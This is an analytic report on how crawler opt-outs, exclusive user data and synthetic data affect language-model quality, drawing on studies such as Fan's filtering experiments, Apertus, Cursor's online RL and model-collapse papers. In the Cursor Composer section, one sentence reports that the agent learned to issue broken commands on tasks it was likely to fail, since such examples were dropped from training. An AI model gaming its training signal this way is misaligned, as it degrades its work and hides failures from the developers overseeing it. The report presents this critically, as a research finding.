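A fact missing from a model's parameters may still be available to an assistant that can search the web. Fan and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles. DeepSeek-R1 answered 99.0% correctly when it could read the relevant article and 91.7% when it couldn't. It may have written questions that it found easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o also answered 89.8% correctly without the articles. Reading the article therefore added only a few points for large models.

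Some sites refuse to let AI systems fetch their pages to answer users' questions, as well as to train on them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that in May 2025, 45% of reputable news sites disallowed ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses for these fetches. Lawenda found that 93% of Czech opt-outs covered only training, while in Poland, Hungary and Germany between 25% and 55% also covered AI search or assistants.

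An assistant can also look up the wrong page. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes a test in which a chatbot for Zurich residents gave an inaccurate figure for the city's population, partly because its search software hadn't picked the most recent source. Search is also little help with missing skills. A model that never learned to read tables well will still read them poorly on a page it fetches.

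### Fan's experiment

Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl. They removed the pages of sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, blocked AI crawlers such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, which cut 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages mainly covered news, science and health.

They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. To see what would happen if the whole news industry refused, they trained a third model on a version that also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4% of the tokens. The table shows scores, in percent, on seven of their ten general tests, next to the score for random guessing.

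| Test | Guessing | All data | Opt-outs removed | News also removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
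| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

The two models' average scores are nearly equal, with the filtered model slightly ahead. That lead comes entirely from WinoGrande. On the other nine tests, the model trained on all the data averaged 41.4 and the filtered model 41.1.

Removing the news publishers also made almost no difference, even on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most. Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to copies of the articles on other sites. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens with a New York Times page, and after filtering, 0.267% still did. One Times article, about a quantum computing laboratory, remained in the data because a blog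 had copied it.

The filtered model did worse in two areas of Pinocchio, a test of factual knowledge. It was weaker on facts from tables, lists and databases, and it was easier to mislead with false claims written to deceive language models. The researchers suspect the first weakness comes from missing science and medical pages, where tables are common, and the second from missing newspapers.

The filtered model also answered slightly fewer questions correctly about what the New York Times had reported. It scored 27.5% on the 1,000 questions, compared with 28.9% for the model trained on all the data and 25% for guessing.

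### Why small models may hide a loss

Several of these tests could hardly have shown a gap, because the models scored near chance. On CommonsenseQA all three did no better than guessing, and on OpenBookQA they did little better. A score of 32 on MMLU is only seven points above chance. Removing a medical journal from the training data can't lower a model's score on medical exam questions it couldn't answer anyway. ARC-Easy and PIQA are more informative, because the models had clearly learned something, but they test school science and common sense, which thousands of sites teach.

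Each score also comes from a single trained model, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance. The difference on WinoGrande is larger, at 5.3 points, but there is no obvious reason why removing pages would help a model work out what a pronoun refers to.

Larger models know far more. Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese open models, scores 24.4% on the New York Times questions at 0.5 billion parameters and 36.4% at 7 billion, and GPT-4o reaches almost 90%. Withholding data could harm larger models either more or less than smaller ones. A large model may need fewer copies of a fact to learn it, so removing some copies would hurt it less. But it can also learn facts from a single page that a small model would never retain, so it would lose more when that page is withheld. Fan and colleagues leave the question open but recommend that developers respect opt-outs.

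The experiment also changed which text the models trained on, but not how much. Both trained on 100 billion tokens, a small part of a collection of trillions. A large developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would have less text if some were withheld. It would have to repeat text, add generated text or train on less.

### Adding medical pages back

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained only on permitted pages and added some of the refused pages in the last part of its training. They tested news, medicine, and mathematics and science separately, and only medicine gave a consistent signal.

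After 100 billion tokens of training, adding the medical pages barely changed the score on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research papers (57.4 to 57.0), or on Pinocchio's public health and science questions (41.5 to 42.1). After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, adding them raised the PubMedQA score from 61.4 to 63.0 and the score on those Pinocchio questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Across all of Pinocchio's categories, however, the medical gap was noticeable after 100 billion tokens and less prominent after the longer training. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether the gap grows as a model trains for longer. The gains are small enough that more runs would be needed to measure them reliably.

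The nine medical sites, which included WebMD, Healthline and the publisher of the journal JAMA, held about 10 billion tokens, and the ten news sites held about 1 billion, compared with 4.5 trillion in the permitted collection. The researchers added refused pages in their natural proportion, so about one token in 450 came from the medical sites and one in 4,500 from the news sites. Because the models saw so little news text, the lack of a visible effect from it is weak evidence about what a large newspaper archive could teach.

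One of the medical sites, BioMed Central, publishes open-access journals whose articles anyone may reuse, but a filter that relies on robots.txt removes them. Some of the medical gap may therefore come from treating a crawler rule as a refusal to share. A developer could close that part of the gap by collecting the papers from an archive that permits it.

### Apertus

Several of the same researchers helped to build Apertus, a family of open models from EPFL, ETH Zürich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they applied opt-outs retroactively to a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training:

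1. They ranked websites by how much text they supply, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They fetched the robots.txt files that these sites had in January 2025.
3. If a site blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every snapshot between 2013 and 2024.
4. If they couldn't find a robots.txt file, they kept the pages.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. The table compares the resulting model, before post-training, with three others. OLMo 2 is also fully open, meaning its developers published the training data. The developers of Llama and Qwen published only the parameters.

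| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General language understanding (average) | 67.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| MMLU | 65.2 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect, several languages) | 69.8 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

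Apertus scored about as well as Llama on language understanding and had the best XCOPA score of the models compared. It did much worse on knowledge, with an MMLU score almost 11 points below Llama's. The opt-outs may not explain this gap, because the models differ in many other ways. OLMo 2 has less than half as many parameters as Apertus, was trained on public data, and still scored higher on MMLU. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining data was in languages other than English, which left less room for text that helps with MMLU, which is in English. The Apertus team also ran short of time to tune the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

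Growing from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Apertus's MMLU score by only 3.6 points, while the same step raised Llama's by 12.5. Poor tuning of the larger model could explain Apertus's smaller gain, and so could missing data, if larger models lose more from it. Telling these explanations apart would require retraining the 70-billion-parameter model with the refused pages included, which would be very expensive for a university project.

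Apertus was also weaker than rival models at mathematics and programming. Hernández-Cano and colleagues link this to its lack of reinforcement learning, which most of those models had received. Developers can do reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program checks, so this weakness has little to do with data being withheld.

Ibrahim interviewed people who use Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted it for Southeast Asian languages, said that truly open developers have to leave out some data and that their models perform worse as a result. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus for translation, described the loss of quality as slight. His colleague Federico Magnolfi said the first version was about two years behind the best American models, but he thought that catching up would take more training, computing power and investment. Imanol Schlag,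 one of the project's leads, says in Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim isn't to compete with private companies' frontier models. The overall lag is therefore poor evidence of how much opt-outs reduce performance.

### Reputable news refuses more often

Even if opt-outs remove little text overall, they could make the remaining text less reliable. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check, for rules against 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the shares were 23% and 4.6%.

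Common Crawl's CCBot is the most important crawler to block for training data. About 48% of the reputable sites blocked it in May 2025, compared with 3% of the misinformation sites. If 5% of the news pages in a collection came from unreliable sites, and all sites were the same size, blocking at these rates would raise that share to about 9%, so most pages would still come from reputable sites.

The groups differ much less in how often they block crawlers at the server. When the researchers sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused them. Most of the misinformation sites that refused had no matching rule in robots.txt, so a count based on that file alone understates how many of them block crawlers.

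Developers also don't necessarily train on every page on the open web. Collections such as FineWeb-Edu keep only pages that a classifier rates as educational, a filter that probably removes many conspiracy sites. A developer with a licence can train on newspapers that block other developers.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training sets or test models. They cite an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which 28% of answers from 11 leading chatbots contained false information after a prompt based on a known false claim. The audit can't show whether blocked newspapers were the reason. Fan's results are more direct but mixed. The filtered model was easier to fool with altered facts, but removing all 1,158 news publishers did not lower its scores on real political claims. A small model can evidently learn the same news from other sites, but it may still get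 worse at spotting a false version of it.

### Patient records and private conversation

Fan's medical result concerns public websites and journals. Hospital records contain other information, such as which drug a patient with Crohn's disease tried first, why her doctor stopped it and how she was five years later. Published case reports cover some of this, but doctors tend to write them about unusual patients. A model trained without hospital records therefore probably knows less about how ordinary treatment goes. Hospitals do train predictive models on their own records, so the records are useful for some predictions. Fan's experiment does not show whether a general assistant would give patients better advice after training on millions of records.

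It is hard to measure what models lose without private conversations, because these may differ from public writing in ways that no exam tests. People explain less to friends, change the subject and leave things unsaid. But models can learn informal language from forums and film subtitles, and they learn how people talk to an assistant from their own users. OpenAI and Mistral also built better models than Meta without owning a social network, as noyb pointed out, which is evidence against a large gap in what models learn.

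Apertus's developers evidently want more conversational data. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that they will receive feedback volunteered by users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton. The partnership shows that a developer without a large product can get such data by asking, but not how much the model was missing.

### Smaller languages and Meta's argument

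Opt-outs removed a smaller share of Apertus's training text in other languages than in English, but languages with little text online have less to spare. Fan's tests were in English, so they can't show whether losing 4% of the text matters for Slovak.

Romansh is one of Switzerland's four official languages and has very few speakers. On translation from its standard written form into German, Apertus 70B scored 44.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 35.6. Apertus did better, even though its developers honoured opt-outs and had far fewer resources than Llama's, because they had set out to collect Romansh data. Apertus has since improved further. *Lia Rumantscha* (2026), on the Swiss trade site persoenlich.com, reports that the Romansh umbrella organisation credits its own translation system with part of the gain.

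SwitzerlandQA, a benchmark of Swiss regional knowledge, indirectly tests Meta's claim that its assistant needs Europeans' posts to understand regional customs. After post-training, Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 70.0, while Apertus, which was built in Switzerland, scored 67.2. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, before it began training on EU users' posts, and Qwen's developer, Alibaba, has no large European social network. A developer therefore doesn't need Europeans' Facebook posts to do well on multiple-choice questions about a European country.

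Meta could reply that understanding customs takes more than knowing facts. A quiz about cantons doesn't test whether an assistant understands a Bavarian joke or knows how formally to address a stranger in Lyon, and people's posts may well help with that. Meta's claim is plausible but unproven. Meta could test it by training two versions of the same model, one with the posts and one without, and asking Europeans to compare their answers.

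### Advice, tone and knowledge of private people

Missing data could change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. After filtering, Fan's collection contained a smaller share of news articles and a larger share of personal blogs. If professional health sites withhold their text and people's accounts of their own diets remain, a model trained on such data might give more anecdotal health advice. Fan and colleagues did not test for this.

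Post-training can correct much of a model's tone without any private data. The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles for the assistant's behaviour, had another model score candidate answers to controversial questions against it, and trained Apertus towards the higher-scoring ones. They also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the principles. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3% of responses were in favour. The least popular principle, at 92.6%, concerned the limits of professional competence, the one most relevant to medical advice. Developers can learn from the survey what people want an assistant to be like, but people who approve of a principle may still dislike the answers it produces.

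A large gap in knowledge about private individuals is desirable. If a model trained on every forum post can reveal which illness ania82 has, and a model trained only on permitted posts can't, the second model is better. An ordinary knowledge test would count her illness as a lost fact, so developers need a separate test on which a low score is good. The desirable and undesirable losses can be closely linked. In the New York Times experiment, the filtered model reproduced shorter stretches of the articles but also learned slightly less of what they reported.

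The Apertus team took two further steps to limit what their model could reveal. They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, except in code and mathematics, where the software made too many mistakes. They also trained the model with the Goldfish objective, which skips about 2% of tokens when calculating the model's errors. The model gets no practice at predicting those tokens, so if it starts to recite a passage, it tends to go wrong at the gaps. The team tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. The model reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen.

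The method prevents recitation, but a model that can't recite ania82's posts could still learn that a woman of her age in her small town has bowel disease. A filter for email addresses wouldn't remove her nickname. As long as the Polish forum stays open to AI assistants, they can also find her posts through search and may use them to answer anyone who asks about ania82, even if the underlying model learned nothing about her in training.

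## Data moats: when exclusive data gives a lasting advantage

Fan and colleagues measured what a model loses when its developer respects refusals. A company with data that nobody else can get cares about the reverse: how much better its model is than its rivals' because of that data, and for how long. People in the industry call a lasting lead of this kind a data moat. Data gives a company a moat only if it meets four conditions:

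1. It is exclusive. Rivals can't collect it, buy it or lawfully copy it.
2. It improves the model at the margin. Adding it to everything the company already trains on makes the model noticeably better.
3. It has no cheap substitute. Rivals can't get a similar improvement from public text, paid experts, generated data or the finished model's answers.
4. It keeps its value or renews itself. The lead doesn't disappear as the data ages.

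Exclusive data gives a lasting advantage only if competitors can't recreate it and it teaches a model something that other data doesn't. A phone company's archive of text messages from 2005 might be exclusive and impossible to recreate, but it would give the company no lead if it taught a model nothing that public chat logs hadn't.

### Advantages that look like a data moat

The companies with the most exclusive data usually also have the most customers and chips, so people can easily credit data for a lead that has other causes. Scale lets a company spread the cost of training over more customers. Distribution lets it put an assistant in front of people who already use its phones or office software. Computing power lets it train larger models and answer more requests. If a rival with the same money, chips and distribution, and equally good engineers, would still build a worse model, data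 is the likely reason.

In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and within days it paused new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that shares in two rival Chinese labs, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17% between 15 and 17 July. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models, lost about 1% each. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, thinks the larger companies were protected by their other assets, including customer relationships and infrastructure. He doesn't claim that the release caused the falls, since other news moved markets that week. Alibaba and Tencent also hold a great deal of private data, so we can't tell from share prices which of their assets investors valued.

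### Learning from customers

The usual argument for data moats describes a loop. More customers produce more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more customers. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright modelled when this loop protects the leader in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020). Two firms compete on price for the same customers, who value each firm's product at

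s + f(min{N, N̄})

Here s is the product's value without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already won the market, and f is the value it has added by learning from its customers in those periods. Once a firm has won N̄ periods, more data adds nothing.

Suppose an established assistant is worth 10 points without customer data and has already gained the most it can from that data, which is 4 points. A new rival also starts at 10 but has a better learning method, so it gains 1 point for each year it wins the market, up to 5. If it won every year, its product would be 4 points worse in the first year, then 3, 2 and 1 worse, level in the fifth year and 1 point better every year after that. In the basic version of the model, the firm that offers customers more value over time wins, with later years counting for less. If each year counts for 95% of the one before,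 the rival's later lead is worth 15.5 points and its early shortfall 9.5, so it can afford to subsidise customers until it catches up. If each year counts for only 90%, the lead is worth 5.9 points and the shortfall 9.0, so the established firm keeps the market.

The established firm starts with more data in both versions. Whether this lead protects it depends on how much the rival can eventually learn and how patient the rival's investors are.

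Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users, in which one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within one user. A smart thermostat mostly learns its owner's habits, which makes the owner reluctant to switch brands but doesn't attract new customers. An assistant's memory of past conversations works similarly. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) calls such memory the strongest form of lock-in yet created, but he offers no measurements. The lock-in may be real, but customers would escape it if they could export the memory to another assistant.

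In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, Hagiu and Wright write that people usually "grossly overestimate" the advantage data gives. Their article *Is knowledge power?* (2021) gives a test close to the four conditions and adds that the improvement must be hard for rivals to copy. If a company studies its users and learns to move a button, for example, rivals can see the change and copy it.

### What ten times the data buys

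Extra data usually helps less the more a company already has. Some of a model's errors would remain however much data of a given kind it had, because the question is ambiguous or the answer isn't in the data. More data can reduce the rest, called reducible error. For illustration, suppose reducible error is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of data. Ten times as much data would then cut reducible error by about 21%.

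| Data compared with a rival | Reducible error compared with the rival's |
| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 7% lower |
| 10 times | 21% lower |
| 100 times | 37% lower |
| 1,000 times | 50% lower |

Suppose the leading assistant gets 10 of every 100 requests wrong, and 4 of those errors are reducible. A rival with a tenth of the data would make 5 reducible errors and get 11 requests wrong. Customers might not notice the difference. In the earlier example of privacy settings, a company that trains on chats by default keeps 19 times as many users' chats, which would cut its reducible error by about a quarter.

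The exponent is an assumption, and a steeper curve would make data more valuable. The formula also applies only when both companies have some data. A rival with none could lack a skill entirely.

Small reductions in error can also be very valuable. Hagiu and Wright give the example of Mobileye, whose systems warn drivers about collisions. A moderate amount of driving data might bring such a system to 90% accuracy, but reaching 99.99% would take far more. Nearly all the value comes from that further improvement, since a car that misses one obstacle in ten is dangerous. A company with little data also has the fewest examples of rare situations, which Hagiu and Wright call edge cases.

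### Four collections of data

Here is how the conditions apply to four collections that people often describe as moats.

| Data | Exclusive? | Improves the model? | Cheap substitute? | Keeps or renews its value? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A social network's posts | Private posts only | Little evidence for a general assistant | Other informal web text | Renews daily |
| A search engine's query log | Yes | Yes, for search | Few for unusual queries | Renews daily |
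| A coding assistant's record of accepted and rejected edits | Yes | Yes, by measured amounts | Simulated tasks, in part | Renews quickly and ages quickly |
| A hospital's archive | Yes | Plausible but unmeasured for a general assistant | Other hospitals' archives | Grows slowly, and old treatments go out of use |

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes how Facebook tightened outside developers' access as the competitive value of its data became clear. But rivals can copy many public posts while logged out, and Reddit sells its posts to competing developers. Private posts are exclusive, but a model may not need them to learn about a region. Llama 3.3 did well on Swiss regional knowledge before Meta had trained on any Europeans' posts. Social network data can still be a strong moat for other products. Hagiu and Wright think rivals have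 no good substitute for TikTok's data on its users' tastes, which it needs to choose the next video.

A query log records what people searched for and which results they chose. Hagiu and Wright cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches. Unusual queries are the edge cases, because a small search engine may never have seen them. The log contains little prose for a language model to learn from, but it could help an assistant find the right page.

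A company can also have a huge amount of data but not the kind it needs. Dennis Mortensen founded x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI) whose software agent arranged meetings by email. When an interviewer suggested that Google's email and calendar data threatened his business, he replied, "They actually have no data set, as in zero." Google had plenty of emails about meetings, but none in which a person negotiated with a software agent.

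If one hospital won't share its records of patients with Crohn's disease, an AI developer can ask another hospital with a similar archive. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop surveillance footage to train software to spot shoplifters, but Hagiu and Wright argue that other start-ups could match that data fairly easily. A centre that treats most of a country's patients with one rare disease has a much stronger moat, but the moat belongs to the centre. An AI developer gains a lasting advantage only if the centre agrees to work with nobody else.

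### What coding tools gain from their users

Coding assistants provide the best measurements, because programmers show what they think of a suggestion by keeping, changing or deleting it. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains Tab on more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scoring, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. A suggestion gains points on average only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, so the model learns to make only those suggestions.

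The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw far fewer bad ones.

Tab's data goes stale quickly. The training method needs programmers' reactions to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it, which takes one and a half to two hours. A rival that obtained last year's log couldn't use it for this training, and Cursor would lose its own supply if programmers left. Cursor's advantage therefore depends more on its current users than on its stored data.

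Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are modest gains on top of training done mostly in simulated coding environments. Training on user data also had an unintended effect. Because Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

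### The Echo study

A team at Tencent reported a larger gain. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, worked on CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that more than 10,000 Tencent Cloud developers used each day. Their system turns ordinary work into training examples:

1. When the assistant is about to suggest code, the system records the code before and after the cursor.
2. It watches the gap between the two until the programmer moves on, and keeps whatever code the programmer left there.
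3. A larger language model trims that code to the piece that would have been useful as a suggestion. Further checks remove errors, passwords and personal details.
4. The team fine-tunes the assistant to produce that piece of code.

They started from DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, gave it extra pretraining on 500 billion tokens of code and used 50,000 of these examples. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside Tencent Cloud, it was 37.6% with the new model and 25.0% with the old one, so one group's corrections seem to have helped other people, as a moat requires.

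The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the internal rise wasn't measured in a randomised trial, and the team kept improving its filters and its mix of examples during the five months. Some of the examples also taught the assistant when to suggest nothing, which raises the acceptance rate without making the code better. The share of all code that the assistant wrote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

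Dong and colleagues see the result as the basis of a "Strategic Moat", because a better assistant attracts more users, whose corrections improve it further. They found no plateau when they increased the data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, though they tested only Python and scored the output by its overlap with reference code.

These figures also support the case against a lasting advantage. CodeBuddy's users made an average of 273 requests each per day, about 2.7 million in total, so 50,000 examples are less than 2% of one day's requests. Filtering must discard many requests, but a rival with only 500 programmers would receive 136,500 a day before filtering. If a dataset this small produces most of the benefit, a new company could collect its own within weeks or months. The moat would be strong only if the gains continued well beyond 200,000 examples.

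Both companies also built on models that anyone can download. According to Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, Composer 2.5 starts from the same open model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8%. Cursor had also trained it on more and harder simulated tasks, so the score can't be credited to its users' data alone. Even so, a company without a frontier model of its own came close to the leaders in the field where it had users.

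### Rivals that catch up

Several developers without many users have kept close to the leaders, which suggests that interaction data isn't decisive. DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund and owned no search engine or social network, yet in January 2025 its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on a broad index of capabilities at its release, though it may have benefited from a rival's data. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using Claude's answers to copy the model, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied this.

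Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that pretraining gives no company a data moat because the text comes mostly from the public internet. He thinks any moat comes from the data companies gather for fine-tuning and from their customers' use of the product. He overstates how open the web still is, because many large sites now refuse crawlers or sell licences. But he is probably right about where a moat would come from, since Fan and colleagues found that models lost little general performance when the sites that refuse crawlers were left out of training.

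### Better algorithms as a rival explanation

On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, instead attributed most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can produce such gains. Anthropic released all three models before September 2025, while it still trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, so it made these gains without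 the large supply of chats that it could have collected by default.

Other estimates also show that leads shrink quickly. The research group Epoch AI, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. For developers catching up with an existing model, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objects that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, drive the result, because later models could easily match them with less computing power. Even a sixfold yearly reduction would quickly erode the lead of a company whose only advantage is its chips.

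It is weaker evidence against data moats, because these studies measure how much computing a developer saves for any reason, including better data. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, therefore calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. A developer that trains on well-chosen corrections from its users could reach a given capability with less computing, and the studies would count that as a better algorithm. Kaplan was also comparing algorithms with computing power, and didn't set out to measure what Anthropic gains from its users' data.

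Defenders of data moats can also argue that the most valuable data is changing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect profits to move to whatever stays scarce as AI makes most output cheap, including records of which results people have checked and found correct. A coding company's log of accepted edits is one such record. The prediction comes from a theoretical model. It is more persuasive for law or medicine, where only an expert or the passage of time can show whether advice was good, than for mathematics and code, where programs can already check many answers.

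The sceptics' best reply is that a company with enough users of its own can collect such records without the leader's users. It can attract users by subsidising a product, as the rival in Hagiu and Wright's model does, or buy a company that already has them. Taboga lists Cursor's developer data among the assets of Elon Musk's xAI after recent acquisitions. Buying an established company is expensive, though, and most start-ups couldn't afford it.

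Taboga considers the durability of data moats an open empirical question. Better algorithms don't necessarily end a data advantage, because the company with more data can use them too. Suppose new methods cut everyone's reducible error by 20% a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's data would need about a year to reach the leader's present level, but the leader would also have improved by then. The rival would stay about a year behind unless a new method needed much less data or the extra data stopped helping. It might lose few customers because of that lag in a market for drafting emails, but many in one for choosing drug doses.

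## Synthetic data as a substitute for restricted data

A developer that can't get a leading competitor's data might generate its own. Developers already pretrain on trillions of generated tokens, and European regulators suggest synthetic data as a less intrusive alternative to scraping. But people use "synthetic data" to mean four different things, all of which still depend on somebody's real data.

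| Kind | How a developer makes it | Real data it still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten text | A model rephrases a real document, for example turning a web page about knots into questions and answers | The document itself |
| Text written from scratch | A model writes something new, such as a textbook chapter about knots | Whatever the generating model learned from |
| Checkable tasks | A model attempts problems, and a program scores the answers | A model pretrained on human text, plus a supply of problems and tests |
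| Distilled answers | The developer records another model's answers and trains on them | Everything the other model's developer collected |

Encryption and opt-outs still limit synthetic data made by rewriting existing text, because a model can't rephrase a message or page that the developer doesn't have. A model can write text from scratch without a source, but it can only draw on its own training and may make things up where that training has gaps. Tasks with checkable answers can add something new. If a model attempts a maths problem 100 times and a program confirms that one attempt is right, the developer has a correct solution that may not have been in anyone's training data.

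### Model collapse

A model's output is an imperfect copy of the text it learned from. A second model trained on that output inherits the errors and adds its own. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when this goes on for several generations:

1. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text from Wikipedia.
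2. The model read each 64-token passage of that text and wrote the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size.
3. They fine-tuned the next model on the artificial dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

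When generators are trained repeatedly on synthetic data, rare material disappears first. Suppose a hospital archive holds a million records, two of which concern a very rare illness. A generator that has learned the archive's proportions perfectly writes a million new records, another generator learns from those in the same way, and so on. The illness has a 14% chance of being missing from the first synthetic archive, a 54% chance by the fifth, and a 71% chance by the tenth. An illness with 2,000 records would almost certainly still appear in the tenth.

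Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error rose over the generations when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. Models trained on an equally large but wholly synthetic set still got worse, though more slowly, so the benefit didn't come only from having more text.

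A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, which probably had less unusual material to lose than human writing does. In a similar test with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the models stopped producing minor details such as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The table compares the error with that of the first generation, a model trained only on the real data.

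| What each new model trains on | Error at generation 10 | Later generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the latest synthetic data | 10 times | Grows without limit |
| Only synthetic data, but more of it each time | About 2.9 times | Grows without limit, slowly |
| The real data and all the synthetic data so far | About 1.55 times | Never exceeds about 1.645 times |

The values in the last row stay bounded because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing pool. Successive batches add errors of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the full sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.645. By the tenth generation, only a tenth of the pool is real data.

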